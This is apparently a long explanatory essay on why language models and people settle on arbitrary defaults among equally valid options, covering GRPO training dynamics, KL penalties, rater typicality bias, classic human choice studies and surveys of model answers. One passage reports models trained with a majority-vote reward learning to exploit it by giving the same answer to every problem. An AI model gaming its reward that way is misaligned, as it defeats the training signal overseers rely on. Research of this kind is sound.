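Lochab and colleagues tested their account on a toy model with 20 possible answers, three of them right, and a separate logit for each answer. They ran GRPO for 300 steps with five random seeds from each of three starting points:

- With the right answers in the ratio 4:2:1, the one that started ahead won all five runs.
- At 1.5:1.2:1, the leader again won all five.
- From an even start, one answer still came to dominate every run. The first answer won three runs, and each of the other two won one.

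The runs with an even start show that sampling alone can produce an arbitrary default. The samples that happened to come up early decided which option won, and another seed would have produced a different model with an equally firm default. Five runs are too few to estimate how often each option wins, but two runs with different winners are enough to show that sampling can decide the default.

The uneven starts may be closer to the usual case, since a pretrained model rarely has exact ties. From an uneven start, training mostly widens the existing lead. In the worked example, the random part of one update to A's log-ratio over B is typically about 0.009, roughly five times the average drift, but the random parts tend to cancel over many steps while the drift accumulates. A rough calculation, which treats the noise as normally distributed and holds errors at 0.1, gives B about one chance in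 a thousand of overtaking A. With a learning rate of 0.1, B's chance rises to about one in six. The learning rate, which has nothing to do with either answer, can therefore affect whether a modest lead in the original text survives.

In large models the evidence is less direct, because nobody can list every right answer and track its probability. Lochab and colleagues added a penalty that favours an even division among right answers and trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The average chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed in the two larger models but fell by two points in the smallest. The share of mathematical expressions in a right solution that appeared in none of the others also rose, from 0.182 to 0.215 on average. So the division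 among right solutions can change with little loss of accuracy, as we'd expect if the reward doesn't determine it. These results don't show whether an individual model's most likely solution arose by chance.

### What happens as errors disappear

The drift requires the model to still make mistakes. If a group contains no wrong answers, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and GRPO makes no update. The drift formula doesn't show this because it uses a single value for the advantage. The table shows what happens as errors become rarer, with A and B kept in the ratio 5 to 4, eight samples, and a learning rate of 0.01. Its last column averages over all groups, including those that produce no update.

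| Probability of an error | Advantage of a right answer | Drift by the formula (nats) | Groups with no error | Average drift over all groups (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0041 | 6% | 0.0037 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.0027 | 43% | 0.0019 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 92% | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 99% | 0.00002 |

The random changes shrink too, but more slowly. When errors have a probability of 0.001, a typical random change is about forty times the average drift. So late in training, sampling noise causes most of the small remaining movement between A and B. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a small population by luck rather than because it helps its carriers.

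A simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, can update on every right answer without comparing it to a group average. Its random changes therefore continue at full size after the model stops making errors, although its average update also falls to zero.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) claims that training can be guaranteed to favor one of several equally good answers. Its appendix models a prompt as a set of equally good options and one bad option, each with its own logit. Theorem C.1 states that under REINFORCE or GRPO, with a small enough learning rate and no penalty for diverging from the earlier model, the probability of a single good option tends to 1 in essentially every run (formally, with probability 1).

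The first part of the proof is an argument that the bad option's probability shrinks to zero. The second part is meant to show that the odds against the leading good option shrink on average at every step, but it doesn't hold once errors have almost vanished, for two reasons.

One problem with the proof applies only to GRPO. The proof requires the average size of the random changes to stay above a minimum, but the bound it gives covers only groups that contain an error. The bound doesn't account for how rare these groups become, and the table shows that 99% of groups may contain no error.

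The other problem with the proof affects both algorithms. Let $u$ be the leader's gain over a rival in one step, measured as the change in the log of their ratio. The step multiplies the rival's odds against the leader by $e^{-u}$, so the proof needs the average of $e^{-u}$ to be below 1. It shows instead that the average of $e^{u}$ is above 1, which isn't enough. If $u$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, both averages are about 1.005, and the rival's odds rise slightly on average. REINFORCE is in a similar position once errors have gone, because the gain is then random with an average of zero.

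The argument works better when errors are common, the learning rate is small and one answer is clearly ahead, since the average gain can then outweigh the noise. Dang and colleagues have therefore given good reason to expect concentration, but they haven't shown that every run must end with a single answer. A GRPO run whose errors vanish quickly could stop while the probability is still split unevenly among the right answers. In Lochab and colleagues' toy runs from the 1.5:1.2:1 start, the entropy among the right answers, a measure of how evenly they share the probability, was still 32% of its maximum after 300 steps, which corresponds to the leading answer having roughly 90% of their combined probability.

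### From one prompt to many

These models give every answer on every prompt its own logit. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies an extreme case in which the model samples several answers to a problem and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority. After prolonged training, models rewarded this way can end up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding cites an experiment in which training on at most 128 problems was stable, but models trained on 512 or more consistently learned to exploit the reward.

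Ding attributes the collapse to directions in a network's weights that move all answers the same way, for instance towards one particular number. A shared direction receives training signal from every problem, while a weight that matters for only one problem receives only that problem's share. A small accidental lean along the shared direction can therefore grow until it overrides the separate answers. When Ding trained a small network whose design ruled out the shared direction, the collapse disappeared, and it returned when he restored that direction.

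A majority-vote reward is higher for more popular answers, so it isn't indifferent, and the collapse it produces may not occur in training with a fixed checker. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt in both kinds of training, so a default that appears on many different prompts could still have begun as one accident. A model can also have a default number without having trained on number requests, since training on other tasks can shift which number it picks.

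### What a KL penalty preserves

Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier model. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If $\pi_0$ is the earlier model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training now aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

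Under this objective the division among right answers matters, and only one division is best. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives a well-known formula that Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, use as their starting point:

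$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Two answers with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was in the earlier model. If good answers A and B start at 0.5 and 0.4, and training removes the errors that make up the other 0.1, they end at 0.556 and 0.444. A weaker KL penalty removes more of the errors but doesn't change the 5 to 4 ratio. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers keep their starting proportions.

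The penalised objective has a definite optimum that isn't collapsed, although Sinha and colleagues treat the penalty as merely opposing a pressure to collapse. Their description is fair for the forces during training, and a weak penalty may take a long time to pull a run back after one option gains an accidental lead. The formula therefore describes where exact optimisation ends, not where a particular run stops.

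Developers also don't always use a KL penalty, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note, and Lochab and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments. When developers do use one, it preserves the ratios of $\pi_0$, which is often a model already trained on example answers rather than the base model. Dang and colleagues point out that such training can make a model overconfident. For example, once a linear classifier has separated its training examples, further training keeps enlarging its weights and pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. A KL penalty added afterwards would preserve the exaggerated lead that this training gave one answer over another.

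Some methods also favour one right answer over another although the checker scores them equally. In one form of self-distillation, the model learns to match the probabilities given by a copy of itself that has seen one of the model's own right answers. The copy sees the more common answer more often, and it gives more probability to answers that resemble the one it has seen. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the optimal ratio between two right answers can then be more uneven than before training. In their toy task with two equally rewarded regions, this method collapsed onto one region at every strength of KL penalty they tried, while GRPO covered both whenever the penalty was above zero.

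### When raters favour familiar text

So far we have assumed that equally good replies get exactly equal scores. A program that checks a number can score them that way, but people comparing two replies may not. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposes that raters have a "typicality bias", meaning that they tend to favour familiar text even when two replies are equally good. If so, a reward learned from their ratings slightly favours familiar text, even though anyone who read the grading instructions would expect it to be indifferent.

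Since a base model gives common text a high probability, its probabilities can serve as a measure of familiarity. Suppose the reward for a reply is its true quality plus a small bonus for familiarity:

$$r(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

Here $q$ is quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{q(y)/\beta}\,e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_0(y)}=\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

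Between two replies of equal quality, training therefore raises the original ratio to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, called the sharpening exponent. Without any bias, the exponent is 1 and the ratio stays the same. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and a ratio of 5 to 4 becomes $5^6$ to $4^6$, or 15,625 to 4,096. This changes a split of about 56 to 44 into about 79 to 21.

The bias behind that change is only 0.11, the amount by which raters score A above B with these values. In the earlier examples, a right answer scored 1 above a wrong one. The formula divides reward differences by $\beta$, so a weak penalty turns even this small difference into a strong default. The same penalty preserves ratios only when the rewards are exactly equal.

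If each reply is a single token, raising the earlier model's probabilities to the power of 6 has the same effect among equally good replies as sampling that model at a temperature of 1/6.

Familiarity is only one possible source of unequal scores. Raters might also prefer longer replies, or numbers that look random to them, and these preferences can favour an answer that was less common in the original text. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an extra reward of 0.022 for B would bring it level with A, and anything more would make B the default. This resembles the small-improvement test, applied during training instead of to the finished model.

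A default produced by self-reinforcement may respond differently. Once B is too rare to sample, even a large bonus for B has no effect, because the model never produces an instance of B to reward. If such a default survives further training against it, that shows only that the model no longer produces B, not that it ranks A above B.

### What each route predicts

A default among equally good answers can arise by chance during training, carry over from the text the model learned from, or result from a hidden reward. These causes can combine, but each leaves different evidence.

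| Route | Which answer leads | Training again with a new seed | Ratios between equally good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of the run | any answer that was nearly tied for the lead | the leader may change | the leader pulls away, while ratios between rare answers change little |
| Inheritance from text | the earlier model's favourite | the same leader | unchanged under a KL penalty, or widened by self-reinforcement |
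| Hidden reward for familiarity | the earlier model's favourite | the same leader | every ratio rises to the same power |
| Hidden reward for something else | whichever answer the graders favour | the same leader | they change in line with the reward differences |

Retraining with a different seed is the clearest way to identify an accidental default, because accident is the only explanation in the table that predicts the favored option will change with the seed. Few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model, but they can compare models that were trained separately. Those models should have different defaults if the defaults are accidental, but should tend to agree if they learned from similar text or similar raters. Agreement alone wouldn't show whether the text or the raters were responsible.

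The ratios between rare answers can help distinguish self-reinforcement from typicality bias. Suppose two valid answers have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 before reward training. Self-reinforcement depends on the gap between probabilities, which is only 0.03 here, so it would hardly change their ratio of 4 to 1. Typicality bias with a sharpening exponent of 6 would raise the ratio to 4,096 to 1. On a plot of the logarithm of each ratio after training against its value before, a KL penalty with an indifferent reward should produce a line with a slope of 1, and typicality bias should produce a steeper one. Low temperature and overconfidence from training on examples can also steepen the line, though neither involves raters' taste, so a tester would need the model's probabilities at temperature 1 from just before and just after the reward stage.

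A hidden reward is easiest to check for when the reward model is available, because researchers can score both replies with it. If the scores differ consistently, the options were never equal under the training reward.

The three routes also differ in what else a default would help to predict. An accidental default reflects the samples in one training run, and there is no particular reason to expect it to go along with other behaviour, except where shared weights have spread it. An inherited default reflects what people wrote. A hidden reward gives the best reason of the three to expect that a trivial default and a more important habit have a common source. If the same graders scored many kinds of reply, they may have favoured the same features in more than one kind.

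## Experiments on people choosing among identical or equal options

Psychologists can't retrain a person from scratch, but they have run other experiments on people choosing among identical or nearly identical options. They have occupied one of a participant's hands, asked participants why they chose as they did, and tested them again a week later. The defaults they found are often strong, and people seldom know what causes them.

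### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the best-known case, which they found by accident. They had tried and failed to manipulate the smell of clothes on display, but noticed that position had an effect. In one survey, they showed 52 passersby a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the shares from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, or 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one survey in seventy. The 378 people shown four different nightgowns had a similar preference for those on the right.

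When the interviewer asked people why they had chosen their pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it, many with a worried glance.

Nisbett and Wilson list the reasons people gave in a related experiment, though not the reasons people gave for their choice of stockings. Students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such word-pair cues, memorising the pair doubled the share who gave the target answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Hardly anyone mentioned the word pairs. Students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. Some of these reasons may have been correct, since about half of those who gave a target answer would have given it without the cue.

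Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices with a plausible theory of what causes such choices, not by remembering how they chose. They admit that the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position only to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. A shopper might report correctly that she compared the knit and that the right-hand pair seemed finer, without knowing that its position made it seem so. This distinction may answer the critics, but an observer who wants to know why shoppers keep choosing the right-hand pair would learn more by rearranging the stockings than from such a report.

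The survey is also not a clear case of picking, because the question implied that one pair was better. A shopper who believed she had found that pair had a reason to name it, though a mistaken one.

### Left, right and middle

People who look from left to right don't consistently choose the right-hand option, as they should if Nisbett and Wilson were correct in guessing that people shop around, passing over the first items they see in favour of later ones. Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, found that when a supermarket stocked a product in four rows, 71% of purchases came from the middle two. People also avoided the ends when they chose a toilet stall or marked a box on a questionnaire. But when they chose among routes of equal length with equally many turns, they avoided the middle ones and most often took the last one available. Christenfeld explores the idea that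 both habits save mental effort, in which case choosing the middle would be a by-product of the task and not a sign that people like the middle.

Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in Japan and got a different result. In four-row displays, shoppers took exactly half of the 616 items from the middle two rows, as expected by chance, and the share taken from each row rose steadily from left to right. In a campus cafeteria, customers took about 129 pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin for every 66 from the left.

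Their preferred explanation is that most people are right-handed. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two other colleagues had put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, supposedly to monitor them, and sent them into a mock shop to collect items from rows of four identical objects. Because of the cuff, participants used their other hand without being told to.

| Setting | Leftmost | Second | Third | Rightmost |
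|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking survey | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |
| Japanese supermarkets, four rows | 21% | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| Mock shop, using the right hand | 8% | 8% | 22% | 62% |
| Mock shop, using the left hand | 63% | 17% | 13% | 7% |

The habit of taking whatever is easiest to reach predicts both rows of the table. It persists when people switch hands, although their default choice reverses. An observer who had seen only the right-handed group might have concluded that they preferred things on the right. Ease of reach can't fully explain the stocking survey, though, because people there only had to say which pair was best.

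Other results are mixed. Nakajima and colleagues cite a replication with athletic socks in which the right-side bias appeared only under time pressure, and studies of shop shelves that found no horizontal bias. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes experiments in which people chose the middle one of five items about 23% of the time, against an expected 20%. The middle pair was also chosen most often when the experimenters pinned five identical pairs of socks in a vertical line. A three-point bias is real across a large group, but it would barely help predict one person's next choice.

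### Why so many people say seven

In 1976 the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka reported stopping 558 people in public and asking each for the first digit from 0 to 9 that came to mind. According to Ansari, when they pooled these answers with those from three earlier studies, 28.4% of the 1,770 people had said 7, nearly three times the 10% expected if every digit were chosen equally often.

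People may choose 7 because they like it, perhaps because of the days of the week or the deadly sins. Kubovy and Psotka tested this explanation by changing the request while keeping 7 available. According to the writer Ian Leslie, only about 17% chose 7 when the range was 6 to 15, and the share was about the same when the range was 0 to 9 again but the experimenter casually added "like 7". In a third variation, 27.7% of 166 people asked for a number in the twenties said 27, but only 15.5% of 139 people asked for one in the seventies said 77.

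Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous. A number the experimenter has just mentioned doesn't look spontaneous, and 77 looks trite. They conjectured that 7 looks spontaneous because it is the only digit left after ruling out the others. The digits 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is a traditional midpoint, the even numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 belong together, and so do 3, 6 and 9, as multiples of three.

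Both ranges contain ten numbers, so 17% is still well above an even share of 10%, and some preference for 7 may remain. Leslie therefore goes a little too far in taking the drop to 17% as a sign that the preference had disappeared. But most of the effect seems to depend on how the answer will look.

On this account, someone who says 7 isn't picking, because although all ten digits satisfy the literal request, she ranks 7 first by a standard that isn't part of it. Her default therefore expresses a preference about how she appears to the experimenter. If she had to choose a locker number that nobody would see, that preference would give her no reason to choose 7.

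### What distinguishes one person from another

A default that most people share reveals little about any one of them. Suppose Anna says 7 35% of the time and other people say it 28% of the time. Hearing a single 7 then multiplies the odds that Anna said it by only 1.25. A group tendency also may not hold for everyone. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger found in *Not all numbers are equal* that adults producing random series from 1 to 10 favoured small numbers, while children, most of them aged 8 to 11, favoured large ones.

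An experimenter can learn about an individual only from habits that differ between people and persist in each person. Long series of digits that people try to make random contain many such habits. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) describes a broad consensus that these series are patterned and predictable, although researchers disagree about how to measure this.

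Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, had 20 students say 300 digits from 1 to 9, one per second, and then do it again after a seven-minute rest. The researchers scored each short pattern by how often it occurred in one series, giving partial credit to near matches in which a digit had moved, changed or dropped out. They then predicted each next digit in the other series by choosing the one that completed the highest-scoring pattern. Using the previous seven digits, they were right 27% of the time, against 11% by chance. Accuracy for individual students ranged from 14% to 46%.

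A stranger's series also helped with prediction, because nearly everyone avoids saying the same digit twice in a row. But the student's own series helped more, so Schulz and colleagues used the difference to identify who had produced a series. They took a reference series, a second by the same student and a third by another student, and guessed that whichever of the other two better predicted the reference series was by the same student. They were wrong 12% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A fresh test might go slightly worse, because 12% was the best result among the eleven lengths of history they tried.

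*A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (Schulz, Baier and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study, which analysed 115 people who each produced two series of 300 digits, 40 minutes apart. Two series by the same person were more similar in their use of patterns than two series by different people in 96.5% of comparisons. Comparing only how often each digit appeared gave 91.8%, even though the instructions had asked people to use all digits equally often.

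The 3.5% error rate applies to one comparison at a time. If one series by Anna is compared with series by 114 strangers, roughly four of the strangers' series will resemble her other series more closely than that one does. Performance was about as good after a week, but only 20 people took the later test, too few to rule out a modest decline.

Schulz and colleagues also checked whether people were reusing familiar numbers. A person's birth date appeared no more or less often in their own series than in other people's. The same was true of telephone numbers and postal codes, which the researchers had for only 20 people. Because they found no sign of reuse, they infer that each person has their own procedure for generating digits, but they did not check many other numbers a person might know well.

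Neither study tested whether the digits people choose predict anything else about them, but *Exploring number space by random digit generation* did. People with a stronger preference for small numbers also tended to place the midpoint of a number interval too low, as if their attention drifted to the left of an imagined number line. In 20 men, the preference also correlated with a leftward bias in judging faces composed of two different halves. It was unrelated to errors in finding the middle of physical lines. With 20 men, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to pass the usual significance test, so the link with faces needs testing in a larger sample. Even if that link holds, the number preference would indicate something about a person's spatial attention rather than their values.

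### Brain activity before arbitrary and consequential choices

The readiness potential is a slow change in voltage, measured by electrodes on the scalp, that builds up before a person moves. Benjamin Libet and his colleagues found that it begins before people report deciding to move, and took it as a sign of an unconscious decision. But Libet's subjects made arbitrary movements with no consequences. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, asked whether the same signal precedes choices that people care about.

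The 18 subjects first rated charities. In the main experiment, they saw two charities at a time and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, the key they pressed determined which charity would get a $1,000 donation. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. Subjects' choices matched their earlier ratings in 91% of the consequential choices but only 52% of the arbitrary ones, where random choice would give 50%.

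The subjects therefore had preferences between the charities, but their arbitrary choices hardly showed them. An observer who saw only the arbitrary blocks might have concluded that the subjects didn't care which charity got the money. Agreement was slightly higher when the two ratings were far apart (54%) than when they were close (49%), but Maoz and colleagues consider the evidence for this difference inconclusive.

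The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but, on average, not before the consequential ones. Consequential choices took more than twice as long, so Maoz and colleagues also compared the faster half of subjects in the consequential blocks with the slower half in the arbitrary blocks, and the difference remained. The evidence that the signal is completely absent before consequential choices is weaker. Their first statistical test was inconclusive, and five of the 18 subjects had a significant downward slope in voltage before consequential choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones.

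Maoz and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold and triggers a movement. The options' values drive the total when the choice matters, but random fluctuations carry it to the threshold when nothing favours either option. Averaging many such fluctuations, aligned at the moment of movement, produces the slow build-up. On this view, the start of the build-up isn't yet a decision. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, add that the early part of the signal doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move.

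A model in which noise makes arbitrary choices can still produce a firm default. In the simplest version, a single total moves at random until it reaches either a left or a right threshold. It is equally likely to reach either one if it starts halfway between them, but if it starts four-fifths of the way from the left threshold to the right one, it ends at the right one 80% of the time. Such a head start, perhaps from having just used the right hand, would make someone press the right key repeatedly without valuing anything on that side. The donation experiment doesn't test this, because its subjects had no such default.

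### Whether a choice can create a preference

Even if a person starts out with no preference, choosing might give her one. Jack Brehm began a long line of experiments on this in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* says that dozens of studies have replicated this "spreading" and describes two well-known explanations. According to cognitive dissonance theory, the good points of the rejected item and the bad points of the chosen one cause discomfort, which people reduce by changing their opinions of the items. According to self-perception theory, people learn what they like by watching what they choose.

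In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that spreading can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with the same rating needn't be equally liked, and the choice reveals which one the person liked more. Suppose that people rate two posters equally although each person really likes one of them a point more, and that 80% choose the one they like more. If the second ratings have only random errors, the average gap between the chosen and the rejected poster will be

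$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times(-1)=0.6$$

The choice has only sorted the posters, but it looks as if choosing has moved them 0.6 points apart because the gap was zero in the first ratings.

To correct for this, a second group can rate the posters twice and choose afterwards. Their choice can't have affected either rating, but sorting the posters by choice will still produce a gap of 0.6 in the second rating. Only a larger gap in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second would be evidence of a change. The objection is also weaker when the options are identical, as the stockings were, because they have no hidden difference in quality that a choice could reveal.

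In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues misled people about what they had chosen. Each participant chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped them and handed over the rejected face as if it were the chosen one. Many people didn't notice. When they later chose between the same two faces again, they favoured the face they wrongly believed they had chosen. They also rated such faces as more attractive when they judged each face separately at the end of the experiment.

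Sorting can't explain this result, because it predicts the opposite. The participants had first chosen the other face, so in the poster example the swapped-in item should come out 0.6 points behind. Believing that one has chosen something can evidently change how much one likes it. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2012) discusses similar experiments on risky choices and political opinions, and *Past decisions do affect future choices* (Arad, 2013) reports an experiment in which earlier decisions influenced later ones.

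People may not notice such a change in themselves. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had written freely shifted towards the view they had defended. When they were asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and said it had not changed.

A shopper who took the right-hand stockings only because of where they lay might therefore come to prefer them, and sincerely say that she always had. If she then turned down a small discount on another pair, she would pass the small-improvement test, but her first choice would have caused the preference it detected. To find out whether a preference caused the choice, an experimenter would have to run the test before she chose.

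## Surveys of what models choose when many answers are equally valid

Kubovy and Psotka asked strangers for a digit and got one answer from each person. Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation, and then ask a hundred other models. Surveys like this show how firm a model's defaults are and how many other models share them. The requests are meant to make all the options equally valid, but some survey designs come much closer to this than others.

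### The One-Word Census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1. Ninety-five of the prompts named a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other was just "Pick a word."

The models answered "Pick a word" with "serendipity" 372 times out of 816, or 46%. The next most common answer, "apple", came up 44 times. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Oak made up 95% of replies for trees, and hammer 95% for tools, so a user who asked three of these models for a tree would get "oak" from all three about 86% of the time. The top answer made up 58% of replies in the median category, but only 23% for virtues, where it was honesty.

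Some of these options are not equally good. Someone who asks for a mountain may well want one they have heard of, which favours Everest. A similar reason is harder to find for choosing oak over maple, or serendipity over any other word.

Limiting replies to one word could have produced some of the agreement, so Parikh asked again without the limit. Oak's share hardly changed, but the limit did affect answers that were people's names. The most common painter was Picasso when models had to use one word and Vincent van Gogh when they didn't.

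Parikh also compared the models with people, using published norms that record the first example each person gave of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people, but the models named it three times in 828 answers. The clearest exception was countries. Two-thirds of the people, who were American undergraduates, named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

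The comparison is imperfect because people listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave eight answers. When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer still accounted for 75% of the models and 34% of the people. These figures measure variety between people and between models. Nobody asked the undergraduates to name a tree eight times, so the norms can't show whether one person would repeat an answer less often than one model does.

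### How much an answer says about the model that gave it

Like the 7 that so many people say, a default that nearly every model shares reveals little about any one of them. Parikh measures this with surprisal, which is high when few other models give the same answer. Suppose the other models gave $N$ answers to a prompt, $n(a)$ of which were the answer $a$, and that there were $V$ distinct answers in all. The surprisal of $a$ is

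$$s(a)=-\log_2\frac{n(a)+1}{N+V}$$

The added 1 and $V$ keep the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Without them, the formula is minus the base-2 logarithm of the answer's share. An answer with a 46% share scores about 1.1 bits, and one with a 1% share scores about 6.6. With 832 answers from the other models and 20 distinct answers, a tree that no other model named would score 9.7 bits.

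Suppose one of the 105 models, chosen at random, gives an answer, and an observer has to guess whether it was model M. If M always answers "serendipity" and the others do so 46% of the time, that answer raises the probability that it was M from about 1% to about 2%. If M always gave a word that the others used only 1% of the time, that word would raise the probability to about 49%.

A model's overall score is the average surprisal of its answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 5.30 bits, followed by Hermes 4 70B at 3.68 and DeepSeek v3.2 at 3.23. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest, at 1.00. The geometric average of its answers' probabilities among the other models was about one half, compared with about 2.5% for Phi-4. Some of Phi-4's unusual answers were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, but 15 of the 22 unique answers that Parikh checked by hand were valid.

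Models that had received little further training, or that hobbyists had tuned to play characters, generally scored higher than the main assistants from large companies. The order of neighbouring models means little because the error ranges of their scores overlap.

A model can score high because it has a firm but unusual default or because it has hardly any default. DeepSeek v3.2 mostly fits the second description. It gave the same answer all eight times in only 7 of the 96 categories, compared with 35 for an earlier DeepSeek model, v3-0324. WizardLM-2, whose answers also varied widely, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94 when Parikh asked again at temperature 0, which made it the most conventional model of all. Parikh could not run this check on every model because 47 of the 105 services ignored the temperature setting.

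Claude Fable 5 has firm defaults. It named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times, while most models answered cheddar and apple. But an unusual default may not be distinctive. Mango accounted for 77% of the fruit answers other than apple, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also answered mango all eight times. Mango made up roughly 13% of all fruit answers, so giving that answer conveys about three bits of information.

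### Changes across releases

Newer models from the same developer tend to give more conventional answers. Among OpenAI's models, surprisal fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Google's, it fell from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Across six large developers, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, which is barely statistically significant.

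That correlation, however, combines large and small models, and the mix changes over time. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer significant. Scores for Anthropic's models fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, then rose to 1.98 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, although Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 1.35. Excluding Anthropic's models makes the overall decline significant again, but Parikh decided to exclude them after seeing the data. The evidence supports a decline in several product lines, but not a general law.

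### Defaults that depend on the wording or the format

The models' collective defaults are stable when the request stays the same. Parikh gave 41 models 31 of the prompts in July 2026 and again in September and October. The answers from the two periods differed only slightly more than two random halves of the same data did.

Small changes to a request can greatly change models' answers. The models answered diamond 30% of the time when asked for "a gemstone", but 44 of them answered diamond 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone". Those 44 models also converged when asked for "an unusual fruit", answering durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

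The format of the reply can also change the answer. In a companion study, *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked for the same kind of answer inside JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories and usually became even more common.

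Unusual defaults were much less stable. Parikh took 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly given something other than the most common answer, and repeated each question 20 more times in each format. Asking for JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of these cases, or 53%, and in 29% the model switched to the most common answer. In JSON, GPT-5.6 Terra switched from always answering mango to always answering apple, while Claude Fable 5 still answered mango in 19 of 20 replies. Asking for JSON could also create a default. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat, but named it every time in JSON.

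So the defaults that best survive a change of format tend to be the ones many models share, which reveal the least about an individual model. Unusual defaults reveal more, but about half of them appear in only one format. An evaluator who saw Terra choose mango in a chat window would wrongly expect the same answer when a program sends the question.

Turning on hidden reasoning can change a model's answers even when the prompt stays the same. Of the 25 models in the census that could answer with or without it, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning, and their average surprisal fell from 2.10 bits to 1.54.

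### Separating position from content

In the census, models had to generate the options themselves. When a prompt lists the options, a model may choose one because of its content or because of its place in the list. Reversing the order can distinguish these two reasons, as rearranging the stockings would have done for Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, an independent report that has not been peer-reviewed, Alonso (2026) had 42 models choose between two ordinary words, such as "sweet" and "bitter", for 30 such pairs. Each model saw each pair ten times in each order. The table shows the results that different ways of choosing would produce, where A is the word that came first in the original order.

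| How the options are chosen | A chosen when listed first | A chosen when listed second | A overall | First option overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Always A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
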